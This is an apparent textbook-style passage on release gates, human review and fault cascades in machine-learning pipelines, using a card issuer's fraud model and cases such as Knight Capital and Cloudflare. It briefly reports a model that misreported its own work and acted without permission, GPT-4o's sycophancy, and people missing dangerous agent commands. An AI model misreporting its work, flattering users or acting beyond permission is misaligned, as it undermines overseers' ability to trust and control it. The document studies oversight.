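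The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system message late that night as a quick fix and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short explanation, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them, but a longer A/B test with the same measures might have looked just as good. The company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

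OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up facts) can block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The company also added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an early phase for volunteers to give feedback.

### How far to trust a tester's doubts

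The GPT-4o case is good evidence that people can notice a fault that no test covers, but weak evidence that their doubts should decide a release. The testers' remarks were vague, and the case is famous because the release went badly. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt that something was off about an update that turned out well. The success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collected also give reason to doubt expert intuition, since most of the ideas that these companies thought worth testing failed. But spotting a fault is a different skill from proposing an improvement, so the same people might be better at spotting faults.

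Frequent false alarms can be acceptable if a missed fault costs enough. Suppose five of the issuer's next 100 releases are harmful, and reviewers have doubts about three of them and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Only about one doubt in seven is justified. Rejecting all 22 releases would cost about EUR 37,000 because of the good ones wrongly rejected. If each harmful release cost EUR 600,000, rejecting them all would still be worthwhile, because it would save EUR 1.8 million. If each cost only EUR 10,000, it would save EUR 30,000, which is less than the cost of the wrong rejections.

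If someone doubts a release, the issuer can hold it for a day instead of rejecting it immediately. The delay costs the issuer EUR 280 and gives an engineer time to turn a vague worry into a specific test. OpenAI might have done the same by asking its testers for the conversations that felt wrong and checking whether the new version agreed with users more often than the old one did.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a model before launch. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had got worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision fits the 2025 promise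 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But no one can observe the harm a cancelled release would have done, so a company that counts only its released models will never learn how many of its rejections were mistakes.

A blind test can measure both kinds of error. The issuer could give its reviewers a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, without telling them which are which, and record how many of each they reject.

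## Where manual work and human review fail

People can notice faults that no test covers, but they cause faults when they run a pipeline by hand and miss many when they check software's work.

### Slips, delays and dependence on one person

A slip is a mistake in a task that a person knows how to do, such as copying a file to the wrong place. Slips are rare in any one step but add up over many. Suppose the card issuer's engineers release each model by hand in 20 steps, and each step has a 0.5% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one slip per release would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, which works out to about five faulty releases a year. A script can contain mistakes too, but it repeats them on every run, so engineers only have to find and fix each one once.

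Manual steps also have to wait for someone who knows how to do them. If only one engineer can retrain the model and that engineer is away for three weeks, the issuer skips three runs. It loses about EUR 11,800 more to staleness but saves EUR 6,000 on training, so the absence costs about EUR 5,800. If the same engineer is also the only one who can roll back a release, a model like the one that lacked refund histories would cost the issuer EUR 40,000 a day until a colleague worked out how to remove it. The issuer should therefore automate or write down the recovery steps before the routine ones.

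### Knight Capital's missed server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' risk controls.

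The fault was in ordinary trading software, but the same could happen when a team releases a model. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Its engineers wrote code for a new trading scheme and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and the new code was supposed to replace it. Knight installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

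When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on a function called Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The eighth server kept sending orders, and in about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares.

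A program that compared the code on all eight servers would have found the gap before the market opened, and an automatic position limit would have prevented most of the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it. The bought and sold positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

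The damage grew because SMARS kept trading at full speed while engineers looked for the cause. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This left the old Power Peg code in place, so flagged orders triggered it on those servers too. An automatic rollback would have done the same. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works with current inputs, and this one didn't because Knight had changed what the flag meant. The card issuer could make a similar mistake by restoring last week's model after changing the definition of one of its features.

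Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. That is plausible, but a second person can also overlook one server in eight, and a script is better suited to comparing the software on all eight.

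### Why people miss faults in automated work

Automating the installation would remove slips of this kind, but someone still has to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial plants and aircraft, that these jobs are harder than they look. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate", so people lose the easy work that gave them practice for the hard work.

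One weakness of human review is that people struggle to keep watching for something rare. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick off a release checklist without noticing what they are checking.

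The half-hour limit applies more directly to an engineer watching a canary release than to one who reviews a model once a week. The weekly reviewer's problem is that faults are so rare. If 2.5% of the issuer's releases are faulty, the reviewer will see about 1.3 faulty models a year, with roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none in a whole year. After a year without faults, the reviewer can easily assume that the next model is fine too.

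Reviewers may also accept a program's output without enough checking, or overlook a problem because the program didn't report it. This tendency is called automation bias, and a page of passed tests makes both mistakes more likely.

When most alarms are false, people may stop responding to them, a problem called alert fatigue. If the issuer monitored 200 statistics a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, its engineers would get about 730 false alarms a year. If there were also five real alarms, more than 99% of the total would be false.

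Unused skills fade, which matters most when a person has to take over. Operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. They also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an engineer woken by an alarm doesn't have that time. Some people also worried that automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely get to practise on them.

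The suggested remedy was a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Twice a year, the card issuer could have each engineer train, release and roll back a model by hand on a test copy of the pipeline.

### Experiments on people working with AI

People who find it hard to check software may make its decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. It compared results using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results.

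The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23, which conventionally counts as a small effect. The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, with a g of −0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis cites, shows both patterns:

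| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying bird images | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The experiments may not represent how companies use AI. Today's systems are also far more capable than those of 2023, so AI probably outperforms people on more tasks now.

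In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision and so could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A release gate can avoid part of this problem by letting the reviewer reject models that pass the automatic tests but not release models that fail them. The reviewer can still reject good models, and the protection weakens if engineers relax the tests because they expect the reviewer to catch bad models.

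Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers. Where people saw explanations of the AI's answers, the effect size g was 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. The positive figure is based on 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

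This is a concern for the card issuer, whose reviewers have to wait at least 30 days to learn whether a model missed more fraud.

How a team combines judgements may also matter. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors. To keep that advantage, a release reviewer could write down a judgement before seeing the automatic test results, because someone who sees the results first is more likely to repeat the tests' errors.

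### What approval rates can and can't show

Companies have much more data on approvals than on how well reviewers catch faults. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined over a million changes that financial firms made to their systems in 2019 and traced a quarter of all high-severity incidents to failed changes. Many firms used a change advisory board to approve important changes. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards never rejected one.

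A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. If 4% of proposed changes were faulty, a perfect board would approve 96%. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that 3.8% of major changes failed, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Those changes failed despite any approval they received, so the boards clearly missed some faults. The figures don't show how many faults the boards stopped.

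Even a board that never rejects a change may have some effect, since engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* mentions the FCA's suggestion that boards may act as "flight control", which would mean keeping changes from colliding rather than checking their quality. Emergency changes, which can skip the usual checks, failed 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than other changes. The FCA thought staff might be more alert to the risks. Emergency changes may also be smaller, so this comparison doesn't show that the usual checks are useless.

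DORA's finding against formal outside approval has the same kind of weakness. In *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), survey respondents whose companies required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. But DORA counts speed as part of performance, so any slow approval step lowers the score. Banks may also have both more approval rules and older systems. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board wasn't correlated with fewer failures, although effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability. The surveys are a good reason not to send every change to a distant committee, but they don't show whether a colleague with enough time and the right evidence catches faults. According to DORA, a colleague's approval can also satisfy rules such as the payment card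 industry's security standard, which require someone other than the author to approve a change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most commands are probably harmless. The 97% also excludes requests that never appeared. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

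Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people stop dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% for commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more requests.

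An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having them review what the check let through would have kept the combined rate below 90%.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with this automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. The result also concerns quick yes-or-no requests, and a two-hour release review could do much better. Even so, the experiment gives an estimate of how many dangerous commands get past people, which the 97% approval rate can't.

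### Designing a review that catches faults

The card issuer can test its own review in a similar way. The review costs EUR 680, so under the expected-cost rule it is worth doing only if it catches at least about 23% of the models that miss more fraud. If it caught 13.6%, as the testers did, it would prevent an expected loss of only EUR 408 per release.

Engineers should plant models with known faults in the review queue, marked so that the release software can't install them. The faults should be of kinds that have got past the automatic tests before, such as an input that is missing at the moment of payment, because obvious faults would make the catch rate look too high. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Keeping the faults only in the review queue avoids most of that danger. Telling reviewers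 the answer as soon as they have decided also gives them the feedback that most of the experiments lacked.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many faults reviewers catch. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that if a sample contains two defects, missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the issuer's reviewers caught 8 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 64%, which includes the break-even rate of 23%. If they caught 16 of 40, it would run from 25% to 57%, which is above break-even. Reviewing 40 faulty models costs EUR 16,000 in labour, plus the cost of reviewing the sound models mixed in with them, while dropping a review that doesn't work would save about EUR 35,000 a year.

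A batch with many faulty models shows how well reviewers catch faults when they expect them. The issuer should also plant a fault every month or two to learn whether reviewers stay alert in ordinary weeks.

**Limiting the workload.** Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability, so reviewers may face more changes and more faulty ones. If six models arrive on a day when an engineer has four hours for reviews, it is better to review two properly than to spend 40 minutes on each. Models with new inputs should go first. The old versions of the other four can stay in service for another day, at a cost of about EUR 280 each if they resemble the fraud model.

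A report that lists only passed tests gives the reviewer little to question. The issuer's report should also show evidence against release: the customer groups for which the new model does worst, a sample of payments on which the old and new models disagree, and every input whose live values differ from the training data. Before seeing the overall verdict, the reviewer should write down the best reason not to release the model.

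The reviewer needs time and the power to stop a release. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a release can go ahead despite a rejection, from a gate that blocks it. The issuer can test the gate by rejecting a harmless trial model and checking that the software does not install it. If nobody responds by the deadline, the old model should stay in service. The reviewer also needs written rules for emergencies. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

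The log should record how often the review changes the outcome, including rejections, delays and requests for changes, and how long each release waited. A reviewer who never changes anything may be missing faults or may have none to find, and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch helps to tell which. If they catch most planted faults but find no real ones for a year, the issuer can probably review fewer releases. If they miss most planted faults, a year without rejections is weak evidence that the models are sound.

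The two figures together also give a rough estimate of how many faulty models reviewers missed. If reviewers stopped two faulty models in two years and their catch rate is 40%, about five models were faulty and about three went into service. The issuer should then search its fraud records for signs of the other three.

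## How one fault spreads through a pipeline and how to limit it

A release review covers one model, but a fault may begin in an earlier step or in another team's software. A cascade is a fault in one step that causes faults in later steps or other systems. Suppose the card issuer's currency converter doubles every amount for a day. The program that averages each cardholder's spending produces wrong averages, the fraud model blocks ordinary payments because they look unusually large, and another program suspends the cards. Only the converter is broken, but an engineer who starts from the suspended cards has to rule out three working programs before finding the fault.

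### The arithmetic of ten unattended steps

Faults in unattended steps add up as slips in a manual release do. If the issuer's pipeline has ten such steps, and each independently goes wrong in 0.5% of runs, then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of runs contain a fault. That means about 2.5 faulty runs a year with weekly retraining and 18 with daily retraining. If automatic checks catch half of the faulty runs, about 2.4% of releases are harmful, which is close to the 2.5% in the issuer's earlier calculations.

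If each fault disappears at the next run, the issuer has a faulty model for about nine days a year whether it retrains daily or weekly. Daily retraining introduces faults seven times as often, but each faulty model stays in service for one day instead of seven. But a fault such as the missing refund histories stays until somebody fixes it, and then the extra runs only add chances for something to break.

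The size of an error can also change as it moves through the steps. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a limit for the error at the end of n steps:

final error ≤ Σ εₖ × (Lₖ₊₁ × Lₖ₊₂ × … × Lₙ)

Here εₖ is the most error step k adds, and L is the largest factor by which a later step multiplies the error it receives. Suppose three steps each add up to one unit of error. The total can reach 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 if every step doubles the error it receives, but only 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 if every step halves it. Early faults therefore deserve the most attention when later steps magnify them. The formula is less useful for a step that makes a yes-or-no decision, because a tiny change in a fraud score can turn an approval into a block.

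*OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far an error spreads by planting one in the first stage of pipelines run by AI agents. The error corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in three-stage pipelines and 4.67 in seven-stage pipelines. Each extra stage added about 0.9 corrupted stages, so later agents rarely corrected the errors they received. The paper attributes part of this growth to the structure of its test chains.

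### Faults with a common cause

The 4.9% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, but real steps share databases, code and permissions. Suppose half of each step's failures come from one shared cause that breaks all ten steps at once. The share of runs with a fault falls to 2.7%, but in one run out of 400, every step fails together, including any checks among them. With daily retraining, this would happen about once a year, whereas it would practically never happen if the steps were independent.

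Shared causes also make extra checks less useful. Two independent checks that each catch half of the faults would together let through a quarter, leaving 1.2% of releases harmful. If both checks read the same stored data and miss the same faults, 2.4% of releases would be harmful, the same as with one check.

*ReCAPA* (2026) defines an error propagation rate for AI agents, which a team can also use to test whether its pipeline's steps fail independently. The rate is the chance of an error k steps after a first error, minus the chance at the same point when there was no first error. If the issuer's training step fails in 0.5% of runs with sound data and in 20.5% of runs with faulty data, the rate is 20 percentage points. A rate near zero means that faults rarely spread. Any one step fails only about once in four years of weekly runs, so the issuer's ordinary records contain too few failures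 to estimate the rate. It would have to plant faults in a test copy of the pipeline.

Such a test should record how each fault got through. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a pipeline built on language models, distinguishes cases of "false assurance" from faults that the pipeline detected but didn't recover from. To address false assurance, a pipeline needs a check that uses different evidence. For detected faults, it needs a way to recover. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help with either problem.

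### Connections between models

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe how faults and changes spread between models. A model mixes its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter how much the model relies on all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

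Shared upstream data are the simplest connection between systems. Suppose the issuer buys a table of merchant categories, and the supplier moves petrol stations into the same category as supermarkets. The outputs of the fraud model, the credit-limit model and the rewards program all change on the same day. Three teams may then investigate what look like three separate problems.

A model can also use another model's output as an input. Suppose another team's model scores merchants for risk from 0 to 100, and its scores for online shops are 10 points too high. The fraud model has learned to allow for this. When the other team corrects its scores without telling anyone, the fraud model treats online shops as safer than they are and approves too many payments. Because of the label delay, weekly retraining can't begin to fix this for a month. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy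 of such an input in use until engineers have tested the new version. The copy becomes outdated, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

Some systems use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. For example, the issuer's collections team might read fraud scores from a log and suspend every card that scores above 90. A new fraud model could block the same payments as the old one but give higher scores, raising suspensions from 500 to 1,000 a day, and every test the fraud team runs would still pass. If programs need permission to read the scores, the list of permissions also serves as a list of consumers.

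When teams correct a model's errors by adding more models on top of it, fixing the original model can cause new errors. Suppose the fraud model gives certain foreign payments a 30% chance of fraud when the true figure is 20%. Instead of retraining it, one team adds a small model that subtracts 10 percentage points, and another team builds a model for foreign hotels on top of that one. If engineers later fix the original model, the small model still subtracts 10 points, so the correct 20% becomes 10%, and the hotel model receives the wrong figure. Eventually, improving any single part makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model to distinguish these payments from others, or building a separate model for them.

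Even an input that barely improves a model's predictions can spread a fault. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a company that changes its product numbers but also keeps the old ones as inputs to the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. Teams can find such inputs by regularly testing the model with each input left out in turn.

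Sculley and colleagues gave no figures for how often any of this happens. Vashishtha (2026), who manages releases of the low-level software on AI computers, gives a recent example in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*. One update lowered each chip's power limit and passed every test of that component, but it slowed a standard training run by 5%. The team behind the update had expected and accepted the slowdown but hadn't told the people responsible for the speed test. The two groups lost three days to the disagreement.

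### Improvements that make the whole system worse

A cascade can begin with a change that improves every model. Suppose a card issuer has three fraud models vote on each payment, and each is wrong on 10% of difficult cases, independently of the others. At least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, in 2.8% of these cases. The issuer then retrains all three on the same better dataset. Each model is now wrong on only 8% of difficult cases, but all three are wrong on the same ones, so the majority's error rate rises to 8%.

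Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, defined a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves one model but makes another model that depends on it worse, even after the dependent model is retrained. They found examples in a system like those in self-driving cars, where one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and others use that estimate to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model reduced the depth error from 1.28 to 1.21. The next table shows the 3D average precision of two kinds of detector, where higher is better.

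| Detector | With the old depth model | With the improved depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new depth model had a lower average error than the old one. Car detection probably got worse because the new model was better at short range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

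The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. Training on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, seems to have made the detector worse at recognising near ones. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new depth model helped both detectors. But Point-RCNN then scored 34.20, no better than it had with the old depth model and all the data.

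The drops for cars are only about one point, and we can't tell from a single system how common the problem is. Wu and colleagues say that improving one model often helps those that depend on it. As a modest precaution, the gate for an upstream model should also test the models that depend on it, first as they are and then after retraining.

### Data faults that take years to appear

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety in India, the United States and Africa. The researchers used the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and cause harm later. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

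The most common trigger, which 54.7% reported, was real-world conditions that were messier than the training data. When wind moved traffic cameras, models stopped detecting violations. A model for eye disease that had trained on clean images failed on images with specks of dust. These cascades took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after release. A lack of expertise in the subject was reported by 43.4%. One team that predicted where poachers would strike learned that most past attacks were missing from its data only after patrollers disputed the locations. Conflicting incentives affected 32.1%, and poor documentation affected 20.8%.

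These are shares of people who remembered a problem, so the issuer can't use them to estimate how often its own pipeline will fail. The researchers also chose fields where data are scarce, while card payments are digital from the start. The long delays are still relevant because the people interviewed had few direct measures of data quality and often judged it by the model's accuracy. The issuer can't measure its own model's accuracy for 30 days.

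### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Faults can also spread in seconds. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models gives each request a bot score, which customers use to decide which automated visitors to admit. The model's inputs come from a feature file that an unattended job rebuilt every five minutes and sent to the whole network. On 18 November 2025 this file caused what Cloudflare (2025) described as its worst outage since 2019. It happened in four steps:

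1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables.
2. The job that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying which database it meant. It now received duplicates, and copied them into the file as extra features.
3. The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the faulty file had more than 200.
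4. The software had no way to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

According to Cloudflare's timeline, customers' traffic showed the first errors at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the job produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network.

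The engineers first tried to repair a storage service that was failing because of the crashes. At 13:05 they switched that service and the login system for customers' applications to an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the damage. The older version read the same faulty file without crashing, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. Switching to an older version gives only partial protection if that version uses the same input that broke the new one.

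By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was to blame. At 14:24 they stopped the job that made it. They then inserted an earlier file by hand and restarted the traffic software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Meanwhile the fault had reached other products. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare tool that distinguishes people from bots, and that tool had failed. Debugging software used so much processing power that it slowed the network. After the main repair, a backlog of logins overloaded the settings page again. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, recorded error pages that fit Cloudflare's explanation.

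Detection took three minutes, but stopping the file took almost three hours more. The job built a new file every five minutes, so it had time to build about 35 more. Software that automatically kept the last file it could read would have prevented most of the damage, even if nobody knew the cause.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare already released software in stages. Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, in *Scaling with safety*, described that system, which tracks the health of services as new code spreads. But configuration files, including the feature file, went everywhere at once. On 5 December 2025, another instant configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then gave the repairs priority over all other work, and on 1 May 2026 it announced that they were complete:

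- **Staged configuration.** Most internal configuration changes now spread gradually, and software monitors each stage and reverses the change if something goes wrong.
- **The last good file.** If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the old one. If it has no old file either, the bot-detection software lets traffic through.
- **Separate customer groups.** Some services run as independent copies for different customers, and changes reach free customers first. Cloudflare is extending this to more systems.
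- **Emergency drills.** More than 200 staff practised emergency repairs on 7 April 2026. The company also created backup access to 18 important services, because the outages had blocked some of its own repair tools.

Cloudflare says the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because software can easily detect a crash. A file that loaded properly but made the bot scores slightly wrong would be much harder to stop.

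The repair work itself caused an outage. Cloudflare let some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses on its network, and staff removed these blocks by hand when customers asked. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers wrote an automatic task to replace this risky manual work. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, so the database returned every block. In 50 minutes, the task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks.

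Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, noted the irony that engineers were automating a dangerous operation to make it safer. The case shows that a new automatic task needs limits from its first day, but it isn't a good argument for keeping the step manual. The task removed blocks one after another, at about 22 a minute, so an engineer was able to stop it before it removed the other three-quarters. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, a program that halts changes that are too fast or too broad. A limit of 50 removals an hour would have stopped this task in under three minutes.

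### Whether speed justifies the risk

Cloudflare refreshed its feature file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. The December change was also urgent because it was meant to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Card thieves also adapt, so the issuer has the same reason to hurry.

Suppose a new kind of fraud costs the issuer EUR 20,000 a day, and a staged release delays the fix by 30 minutes, at a cost of about EUR 420. A faulty release that blocked every payment for three hours would cost about EUR 610,000. If staging prevents nearly all of that loss, it is worth the delay when more than about one in 1,500 urgent releases would fail this badly, and few teams could show that their failure rate is lower than that.

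The calculation is harder for a file that changes every five minutes, because a 30-minute release would have six versions in progress at once. But much of the protection takes almost no time. Loading each file on one test machine takes seconds, and would have revealed the November fault because the software crashed as it read the file. Keeping the previous file for a few extra minutes also takes few resources. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant worldwide changes are "rarely necessary". The speed of attackers therefore justifies shortening the stages but not removing them.

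### Placing stops where faults spread faster than people notice

The issuer can start by mapping every dataset, model, configuration file and program, with an arrow from each to everything that reads it. Access logs will include some readers that nobody registered. Sculley and colleagues recommend labelling every data source so that software can trace these connections.

The engineers then write down, for each arrow, how long a fault takes to spread and how long they take to notice it. Where they can, they should measure the time to notice by planting faults. They should put a stop wherever a fault spreads faster than they notice it.

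| Connection | Time to spread | Time to notice without a stop | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amounts to spending averages | Minutes | Hours or days | Hold the update if the median amount changes by half overnight |
| Merchant-risk scores to fraud model | One night | Up to 30 days | Use a frozen copy until the new scores pass a test |
| New fraud model to all payments | Minutes | A day for wrongful blocks, 30 days for missed fraud | Canary release and a shadow run |
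| Fraud scores to card suspensions | Seconds | Days, when cardholders complain | Pause after 700 suspensions in a day |
| Stored payments to the next model | About a month | Unknown | Quarantine records from any faulty period |

The damage from a fault is roughly the share of payments it affects, times the daily loss if it affected all of them, times the days until somebody stops it. The refund-history fault, which cost EUR 1.2 million, would have cost EUR 12,000 if it had affected 10% of payments for three days. Reducing the share can increase the number of days, because the same fault takes longer to detect with a smaller canary.

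Each stop also needs a default action. If the new fraud model can't load, keeping last week's model costs the issuer EUR 280 a day. If no model is usable, approving every payment costs EUR 200,000 a day, and blocking every payment costs almost EUR 5 million a day. The issuer should then approve every payment, unless it expects thieves to notice and increase fraud about 25-fold.

A badly designed stopping rule can halt a release because of problems that existed before it. One of Vashishtha's updates halted at night because too many machines had restarted badly, but those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. Comparing each machine with its own earlier state would have avoided the false alarm. Vashishtha's team also updates test machines to each new release and rolls them back 20 times, because some updates change things that a rollback can't simply undo.

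In a machine-learning pipeline, the most important damage that outlasts a fault is damage to data. After Cloudflare stopped its faulty task in February, restoring the deleted settings took more than four hours. Rolling back a model also does not remove bad data from the training set. Suppose the currency converter doubles amounts for three days, and the issuer trains a new model each week on the latest 90 days of labelled payments. Engineers fix the converter, restore last week's model and consider the incident over. When the labels for those three days arrive about a month later, the doubled amounts enter the training data and make up about 3% of it for the next 13 weekly runs.

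The engineers therefore have to correct or exclude the affected records, recompute the cardholders' averages and repair the test data that the gate uses. They also have to find every model trained on the bad records. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) proposed logging the inputs, outputs and origins of data at every step so that engineers can trace such faults. Without those logs, the issuer may have to discard every model trained since the fault began. Even with them, it can't recover the true labels of good payments that the faulty model blocked, and the missing labels can affect later models.

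## How retraining on a model's own effects compounds errors

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape the data used to train its successor. Unlike the Cloudflare failure, which engineers noticed within minutes, such a loop can do damage for months without setting off an alarm. Every training run finishes, each new model passes its tests, and no release is much worse than the one before. The tests miss the decline because their labels come from the same loop as the training data.

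Suppose the card issuer has no true labels for the payments it blocks, so it counts them all as fraud. Each day's data then contain 6,990 supposed frauds: 6,390 blocked payments and the 600 frauds that got through. But 4,990 of the blocked payments are actually good. A new model that made exactly the same decisions as the old one would appear to block 91% of fraud, instead of the true 70%, and no good payments. A better model that let half of those good payments through would appear to block only 56% of fraud, so the gate would reject it.

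### Four routes back into the training data

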